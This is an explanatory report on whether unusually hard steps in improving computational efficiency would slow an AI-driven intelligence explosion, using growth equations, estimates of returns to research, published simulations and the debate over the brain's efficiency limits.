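# Do hard steps in computational efficiency limit an intelligence explosion?

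## What an intelligence explosion is and how computing becomes more efficient

An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. The speed of this progress depends partly on how hard each further improvement is to find, and some are much harder than others. Suppose AI takes over AI research when forty improvements remain, each of which would halve the computation that a model needs. Most would each take a good human team a few months, but a handful would each take a century. Would the AI systems find all forty quickly, or would they get stuck on the first very hard one?

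### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make.

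Much of the later debate has been about the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can improve on its own design, the improvement may be small or slow. The philosopher David Chalmers identified the missing premise, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the "proportionality thesis". According to this thesis, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If the thesis is false, each round of improvement may be smaller than the last, and the process may die out.

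Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this outcome the "intelligence fizzle" and gives a formula for it. If *w* units of thinking yield an improvement of log *w*, then reinvesting that improvement yields log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and base-10 logarithms, the first round gives 3, and the second and all later rounds give 3.0013 to four decimal places, so for practical purposes the machine stops improving after the first round.

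Yudkowsky bases the opposing case on human history. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance from earlier hominids to modern humans. People then invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. This is a reason to expect AI to improve faster than people have, but a weaker reason to expect uninterrupted improvement, since evolution produced larger brains through a different kind of search from the one engineers use.

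The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reduced the disagreement to a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ recalcitrance

Effort here means design work weighted by its quality, which Bostrom calls "optimisation power". Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a further gain requires. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, improvement comes twice as fast. If effort doubles but recalcitrance rises tenfold, improvement slows to a fifth of its earlier rate. Good's argument is about effort, which grows as the systems doing the research get better. Hard steps affect recalcitrance, and the formula does not determine whether that climbs steadily, jumps or falls.

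### Computational efficiency and effective compute

This report measures gains by computational efficiency, or how little computation, energy or money a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a model scores 80% on a science test after training that took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a year later another model reaches 80% after 10²³. The second model needed a tenth of the computation, so training has become ten times as efficient. The comparison requires a fixed score. If the later model had scored 90% and used more computation, the two results alone would not show which was more efficient.

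The measured rate of improvement also depends on the test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

Training a model and running it both take computation, and efficiency gains in each affect the feedback loop differently. If a laboratory halves the computation it takes to run its automated researcher, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That makes OpenAI's daily output equivalent to the work of 20 million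 researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Doubling the efficiency of running the model would raise the estimate to 40 million. These figures assume that AI systems as good as expert researchers would take about as much computation to run as today's systems do.

More efficient training lets the laboratory train a more capable model on the chips it already has, but nobody has a good way to convert "more capable" into a number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues assume a one-to-one relation in their model and call the assumption questionable. It could easily be too low, because a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher.

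Efficiency gains come from better hardware, algorithms and data. Hardware becomes more efficient when chips deliver more computation per dollar or per unit of energy. Algorithms become more efficient when a better learning method reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Better data has a similar effect, because a model may learn more per operation from well-chosen text, or from problems whose answers a program can check, than from a random scrape of the internet. Writers on the subject usually count algorithms and data together as software.

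These gains multiply. For example, a laboratory with a fixed budget might get new chips that double its computation per dollar, a new algorithm that needs a fifth of the operations, and better data that halves the requirement again. It could then do work that would have taken 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 times its original computation with the old software. This combined quantity is usually called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the example, physical computation doubles and software efficiency rises tenfold, so effective compute rises twentyfold.

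Because the factors multiply, researchers tend to count in doublings or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which they can add up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three orders of magnitude, has produced an advance about as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4.

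Multiplying the gains gives only an approximate total, because some gains depend on others. The transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, saves a lot of computation in large training runs but little in small ones. This kind of algorithmic change is a scale-dependent improvement, and its factor in the product would be smaller if the laboratory had fewer chips.

### The efficiency ladder

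The possible gains can be pictured as an efficiency ladder, a sequence of steps that each take some amount of research to find. A step's size is the factor by which it raises efficiency. Research is measured as total effort, adjusted for the speed and skill of whoever does the work. A hard step takes far more research than the typical step. In Bostrom's terms, the recalcitrance at a given point on the ladder is the research needed to find the next step, relative to that step's size.

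Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. If each step were a doubling, that would be about 43 steps. The figure is a rough guess, because nobody has observed the upper part of this range, but it suggests that a software feedback loop would have a lot of room for improvement and many points at which it could run into a hard step.

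People use the word "bottleneck" for both hard steps and input bottlenecks, but the two are different. An input bottleneck is a shortage of something research needs besides thinking, such as chips, data or time, so a laboratory might have the right idea but have to wait for chips to test it. A laboratory faces a hard step when it has idle chips but no idea worth testing.

The research effort needed for each step on the ladder could follow several patterns. The invented numbers below are the researcher-years needed for each step on three six-step ladders. Every step doubles efficiency.

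| Shape of the ladder | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rises smoothly | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 126 |
| Easy gains first, hard ones after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 126 |
| Easy and hard gains in no order | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 126 |

All three ladders reach a 64-fold gain with the same total effort, but the first eightfold gain takes 14 researcher-years on the smooth ladder, 6 on the one with easy gains first and 44 on the mixed one.

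If gains get harder smoothly, progress speeds up or slows down gradually, depending on whether research input grows faster than the effort needed for the next step. If the easy gains come first, progress is fast at first and then abruptly becomes much slower. If easy and hard gains come in no particular order, bursts of progress alternate with plateaus, periods in which measured performance does not improve.

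Both pictures have some support. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. That fits a smooth rise in difficulty, but a trend across a whole field averages over many separate discoveries, so it could hide large differences in difficulty from one discovery to the next. If researchers could tell in advance how much work each gain would take, they would pursue the easy ones first.

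Researchers often cannot tell which gains will be easy, and sometimes the easy gains depend on a hard one. Nobody could tune a transformer, for example, before somebody had invented it. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes recent AI research in much this way. Most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Ideas that change the whole approach, such as the transformer, arrive years apart. This looks like a mix of easy and hard steps, but the gaps between big ideas are only indirect evidence of difficulty, because an idea may also arrive late if few people were looking for it.

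Anthropic also considers the possibility that progress stalls until someone finds a replacement for the transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed its trend. That is decent evidence against a gradual slowdown, which should show up in the trend early. It is much weaker evidence against a hard step among easier ones, because progress can look normal until it reaches the hard one.

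### Software, chips and factories

AI can improve AI in more than one way, and a hard step in one need not block the others. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI systems improve.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and data. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips for existing factories. A new design can go into production within weeks, but replacing the stock of chips takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories. This takes years, though robots might shorten that.

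A software intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating progress produced by the software loop alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues call an explosion that also requires better chips an "AI-technology" explosion, and one that requires more chip factories as well a "full-stack" explosion. They estimate that software could add 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute, better chip technology about 6 more, and greater chip production about 5 more, or about 14 if industry captured all of the sun's energy from space.

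The software loop gets most of the attention because it is the fastest. A laboratory can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Hard steps also matter most in this loop. With the number of chips fixed, a laboratory that has automated its research can enlarge its research workforce only by improving its software, and at a hard step the software has stopped improving. Davidson and colleagues expect that even if the software loop levels off early, better and more plentiful chips would later allow new software gains. A stall in software could then be temporary, but it would last as long as it takes to make the chips.

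People still play a large part in this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged the results, however, and the company did not expect research as a whole to speed up by as much as such figures might suggest. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

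## When faster research outruns rising difficulty

The easiest case to analyse is the one in which the difficulty of improving efficiency rises smoothly. If AI does the research, each efficiency gain uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next gain harder to find, but it also enlarges the workforce looking for it. Economists have a standard equation for working out which effect is stronger.

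### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. It can take this form:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is computational efficiency, *R* is research input, and the constant *c* sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well effort adds up when researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given team can achieve halves each time efficiency doubles.

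When people do the research, *R* does not depend on *A*, so a team of constant size improves efficiency more slowly as *A* rises. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β, which means efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research input doubles.

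Now let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R*, and letting the constant absorb the difference, gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* = λ/β is above 1, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If *r* is 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows how many years each doubling takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

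| Returns to research | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| *r* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

At *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to only about 3.4 years, at which point efficiency would in theory be infinite. No real system can reach infinite efficiency, so *r* has to fall before then.

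While *r* determines whether growth speeds up, λ affects how sharply it does so. Suppose *r* is still 2, but λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15. Each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about ten years in total. An intelligence explosion with such a low λ would take a while to become noticeable.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the same point with research papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit within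 eight months of the start. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

Software progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast for a while. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

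All of this depends on *R* rising in proportion to *A*, which it doesn't for most inventions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It presumably saved Xerox's engineers some time as they worked on the next model, but this feedback loop faded almost immediately because copying documents is a very small part of designing a photocopier.

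Research input is much more likely to rise in proportion to efficiency when AI does all the research, but it still may not. If doubling efficiency raised research input by only 50%, *r* would have to exceed 1.71 for growth to accelerate. If the laboratory used the gain to train a smarter model, research input might more than double, and an *r* somewhat below 1 would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues treat the response of research input to efficiency as a separate quantity to measure.

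### Estimates of the returns to research

AI has not yet done all of its own research, so estimates of *r* come from the record of human researchers. Each estimate is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from the research group Epoch AI.

The best data are for image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of research input. Its median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The central estimates for other fields differ a lot:

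| Field | *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is Eth and Davidson's own rough calculation. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. They rightly warn against putting much weight on it. Most programmers do not work on better algorithms, and the number who do may have grown at quite a different rate.

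Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, most of which cover only the efficiency of an algorithm or of training. Laboratories also improve models after the main training and make them run faster. These gains multiply with the others and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out, might double *r* again. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* under recent conditions is therefore about 1 to 4.

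They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 for a software intelligence explosion. Researchers had more chips every year over the period of the data, so some of the progress that is credited to people under this method may have come from running more experiments. More chips also let researchers work at scales that nobody had tried before, where scale-dependent improvements may have been easy to find. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy improvements would run out.

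1 is near the middle of the range for the case that matters, and Eth and Davidson conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely". MacAskill and Moorhouse think accelerating progress is about as likely as not.

The choice of research input can also determine whether *r* is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that, each year, training efficiency for language models triples, staff at the leading laboratories grow two- to threefold, and the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in staff (taken as 2.5-fold) gives an *r* of 1.2, while dividing it by the growth in chips gives 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues would weight each input by its share of research spending, but the laboratories do not publish those shares. They also cite a much higher estimate for efficiency, a tenfold gain each year from all software improvements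 together, which gives an *r* of about 1.9 to 2.5.

More recent estimates of *r* are fairly high. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They call the data limited and the modelling assumptions stylised, and the result also depends on *r* staying that high over a very large range of improvement.

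### A simulation with a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, drops the assumption that *r* stays constant. They simulate what happens after a company has AI that can do all of its research. They cap how good software can get and subtract a fixed amount from *r* every time software doubles, so that *r* is zero at the cap.

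They arrive at a starting value for *r* through a chain of adjustments to Epoch AI's figure for image recognition:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
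| Easy improvements used up before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting figure, but only because large corrections in both directions happen to cancel. The first correction matters most. It reflects Davidson and Houlden's estimate that when a laboratory doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model, the improvement is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this correction, the figure in the fifth row would be 0.86, and software progress would slow down from the start.

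They also made a separate estimate of *r* that counts only savings in the cost of running a model, and got 1 to 2. They did not apply the two corrections for fixed hardware, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.7. A similar cut here would put most of the range below 1.

To allow for this uncertainty, the simulations draw *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They take three other inputs.

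The first is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress speeds up by much less, since the systems get in each other's way and compete for the same chips to run experiments. The answers of five AI researchers in a survey implied that software progress would become 10 to 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was asked. Davidson and Houlden use a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

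Another input is λ, which sets how much extra AI labour speeds up progress in the growth equation. They start from 0.6 and halve it because they credit half of software progress to labour and half to experiments. Their median is therefore 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6.

The last input is how far training efficiency can improve before it reaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they treat as equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

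They report their results in years of overall AI progress, from software and chips together, at the pace of 2020 to 2024:

| Progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Most of this comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress stays eight times as fast for a year, that year brings eight years' worth of software progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so this counts as four years of overall AI progress. The feedback loop adds little in the median case. At an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Progress then starts to slow when *r* drops below 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The middle of their range puts the ceiling eleven orders of magnitude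 away, so the slowdown starts after a bit less than two.

Making ten years of progress in one year would require an average speed-up of 20. To reach that average, *r* usually has to start well above 1, and the ceiling has to be far away. If *r* started at 2.4, for example, software would keep accelerating until it was 58% of the way to the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which new models need retraining from scratch, and the results barely changed. Another version, in which AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, mainly because they started it with a higher *r* and more room for improvement. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

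The steady decline in *r* is the assumption I would trust least, if it were a matter of betting on one: 

nobody has watched software approach its limits, so there is no record of how *r* behaves on the way. Davidson and Houlden say themselves that returns could collapse far below the ceiling, perhaps because the remaining gains need enormous experiments, or could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

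### How much efficiency is left

Estimates of the ceiling usually start from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computation is enough for human-level learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while the person grows up. They projected that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with about 10²⁹. If a model trained on that scale were as capable as a person, it would have used 100,000 times as much computation. Closing the gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency.

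Both numbers are uncertain. Nobody knows how much computation the brain does, and if a model needed only a tenth as much training to match a person, the gap would shrink to a factor of 10,000. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by estimating the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible learning, and list seven ways to improve on it:

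| Source of improvement | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only studying what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
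| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then add the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning, which gives their range of 6 to 16.

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2022. Under these laws, a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation when it is trained on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, which play a similar role to parameters. If it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 synapses. By the Chinchilla rule, the brain is far too large for so little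 data. A much smaller network trained on much more data should do equally well with about 30,000 times less computation.

James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Davidson, he discusses how the rule, taken literally, implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. A brain that small seems very unlikely to match a person at research, however long it studied. The rule describes language models learning from text, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a different kind of network so far outside the range of the original experiments. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain might follow a completely different rule.

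Dropping the item makes less difference than one might expect, because the other six still multiply to between three and nine orders of magnitude. But those six are also guesses, and most of them aren't based on any experiment.

Past progress provides little evidence for gains on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is just under three orders of magnitude, or about half the lowest estimate of what remains. Seven years of human research is too little to show that the rest is out of reach, but anyone who uses the upper half of the range is extrapolating far beyond this record.

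### Whether the brain is already near the limit

Some people think there is much less room to improve on the brain's efficiency. The engineer Jacob Cannell makes the best-known case in his essay *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits on speed, energy use and memory. If he is right, AI could not become vastly more efficient than a person without some exotic new kind of computer.

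The argument starts from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat. A brain uses far more energy for each operation, but Cannell argues that most of the difference is unavoidable. By his figures, a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt, and an analogue multiplication like those a synapse performs takes about 6,000. Moving signals along wires takes still more energy.

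*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an April 2023 reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each of these steps. A computer can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably, then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs a minimum of about 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

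Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like the brain, dissipate the energy of each bit as they compute. He agreed that other designs could eventually do better, but pointed out that hardly anyone is working on them. This is a considerable retreat from a limit set by physics to one set by current engineering, which AI researchers might be able to overcome.

Even the narrower claim is disputed. A 2023 contest invited technical objections to Cannell's essay, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning entries. One winner calculated that an ordinary type of coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules as heat per bit per millimetre, compared with the 10 femtojoules Cannell had given as a theoretical minimum. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical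 of it, though he still thought many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible.

Two physicists had taken the opposing view some years earlier, in interviews with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert observed that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and expected the process to be very far from the theoretical limit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

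For a software intelligence explosion, though, the energy cost of an operation is mostly irrelevant, since software gains come from using fewer operations. Limits on energy per operation matter for the chip technology loop. Cannell argues separately about software that neural networks improve predictably as they grow and that he foresaw their success. In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's reply, he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative", and he expects at least some further gains.

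Suppose he is right anyway, and no software can learn more efficiently than the brain. Davidson and Houlden's estimate would still put that ceiling two to six orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researchers. The feedback loop could continue, but it would not accelerate for long. With four orders of magnitude left and a starting *r* of 1.2, *r* would fall below 1 after roughly a fivefold gain under their rule.

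### What the smooth equation leaves out

In the growth equation, difficulty rises by the same factor with each doubling. At an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 1, every doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. The ceiling in Davidson and Houlden's simulation gradually makes the later doublings harder still. Neither the equation nor the simulation allows for a hard step that takes fifty times as much research as the steps on either side of it. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they leave out both a radical new approach and the possibility that the present one stops yielding progress soon after full automation, so they expect that they have underestimated the chances of very fast and very slow outcomes.

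There is a reasonable argument that progress follows a smooth curve. Eth and Davidson point out that a field usually has many problems that people can work on independently, and that their difficulty varies over orders of magnitude. Researchers solve the easier ones first, so each doubling of total effort yields a similar proportional gain. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades.

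Faster research is more likely to outrun rising difficulty if problems can be solved independently. Researchers stuck on one problem can then make progress on another, so total efficiency keeps rising. But if all the other gains depend on the problem they are stuck on, they can't make progress until they solve it.

Progress can also be uneven because AI is better at improving some parts of a system than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, each of which adds to the total compute used. Suppose each process uses half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and even an infinite gain would cut it by only 50%. They expect this kind of imbalance to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls until AI learns to improve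 the other part.

A hard step might not show up in the historical estimates of *r*. At one doubling every nine months, the ten years of data on image recognition contain about 13 doublings. If one doubling in fifty were extremely hard, and the hard ones were randomly distributed, there would be a 77% chance that none of those 13 was hard. A software loop would need about 37 doublings to improve efficiency by eleven orders of magnitude, and more likely than not at least one of them would be extremely hard.

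## What one very hard step does to the feedback loop

How long an extremely hard step delays the feedback loop depends on how fast research has become by the time the AI systems reach it. A simple invented example illustrates the arithmetic.

### Cost divided by speed

Give each step on the efficiency ladder a cost and a gain. The cost is the research needed to find it, measured in years of work at the speed research had at the start. The gain is the factor by which the step speeds up all later research. Then

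time for a step = cost ÷ research speed reached so far

Research speed starts at 1, and each completed step multiplies it by that step's gain.

Suppose there are ten easy steps, each of which would take one year at the original research speed and doubles the speed of research. The first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and the tenth about 17 hours. Together they take about two years and make research 1,024 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar series in a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI doubles the speed of computers.

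A hard step that would take 1,000 years at the initial speed takes 1,000 ÷ 1,024 years, or just under one, after the ten easy steps. That is 500 times as long as the step before it, so the laboratory would certainly notice a plateau, but it is no longer than the first easy step took. A hard step that would take 100,000 years at the initial speed would still take about 98 years.

The same hard step takes far longer if it comes earlier:

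| Easy steps completed first | Research speed | Time for a step of cost 1,000 | Time for a step of cost 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 3 | 8 | 125 years | 12,500 years |
| 5 | 32 | 31 years | 3,125 years |
| 8 | 256 | 3.9 years | 391 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 year | 98 years |
| 15 | 32,768 | 11 days | 3.1 years |

A hard step stalls the loop only if its difficulty, relative to the first easy step, exceeds the speed-up already gained. If its relative difficulty is less than the speed-up, the hard step takes less time than the first easy one did.

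*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has a continuous version of this sum, in which each small gain in capability is divided by the speed of progress at that point, and the results are added to give the time needed to reach some level of capability. A slow stretch adds a large but finite amount of time, and the loop can continue afterwards. The loop would end only if progress stopped completely at some point.

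The example favours the feedback loop by assuming that the easy steps never get harder. Suppose instead that each takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, which is the smooth case with an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 1. The first ten steps then take 6.3 years, and an ordinary eleventh step takes about 320 times as much work as the first. A step that takes 1,000 times as much work as the first is now only about three times as hard as its neighbours, and still takes a year. But a step a thousand times as hard as its neighbours would take about 315 years, because the rising difficulty of the ordinary steps offsets most of the speed-up that would otherwise have shortened the hard one.

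### How efficiency turns into research speed

Each step in the example doubles research speed, but a step on the efficiency ladder doubles efficiency, which less than doubles research speed if λ is below 1. The second row below uses a λ of 0.5, and the third uses Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3.

| Increase in research speed from each easy step | Time for the ten easy steps | Research speed afterwards | Time for the step of cost 1,000 |
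|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.0 years | 1,024 | 1.0 year |
| 1.41 times | 3.3 years | 32 | 31 years |
| 1.23 times | 4.7 years | 8 | 125 years |

The easy steps take a little over twice as long in the bottom row as in the top row, while the hard step takes 128 times as long. A laboratory could therefore complete all ten easy steps quickly and still be badly placed for the hard eleventh step. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, similarly warns that progress will not necessarily keep accelerating just because AI gets better at improving AI for a few generations.

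More copies of an AI system may also be the wrong kind of help, since many mediocre researchers may not replace an exceptional one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency determines how much work AI does on the tasks it can perform, while capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. People have to do the remaining tasks, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

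In this model, unlimited computation still leaves a maximum research speed, which depends on the share of tasks that only people can do:

maximum speed-up = (share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61; a value of zero would mean that no replacement is possible. If AI can do half of the tasks, research can never go more than about 6 times as fast as it did with people alone. The hard step, which would take people alone 1,000 years, would then take about 170 years, however many efficiency gains came before it. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times as fast, and the hard step could take less than three years.

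Tadepalli finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and that the slower of the two limits the overall pace. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Both improve smoothly in his model, so the 49% doesn't include the effect of a hard step. One research task that AI found extremely hard to learn could delay capability gains while efficiency kept rising.

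### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that a self-improving AI faces "bottleneck or breakthrough". Either it gets stuck until people help it, as every AI had until then, or it enters a fast intelligence explosion. He thought few AI systems would improve themselves slowly and steadily, and that any that did would be moving towards an explosion anyway.

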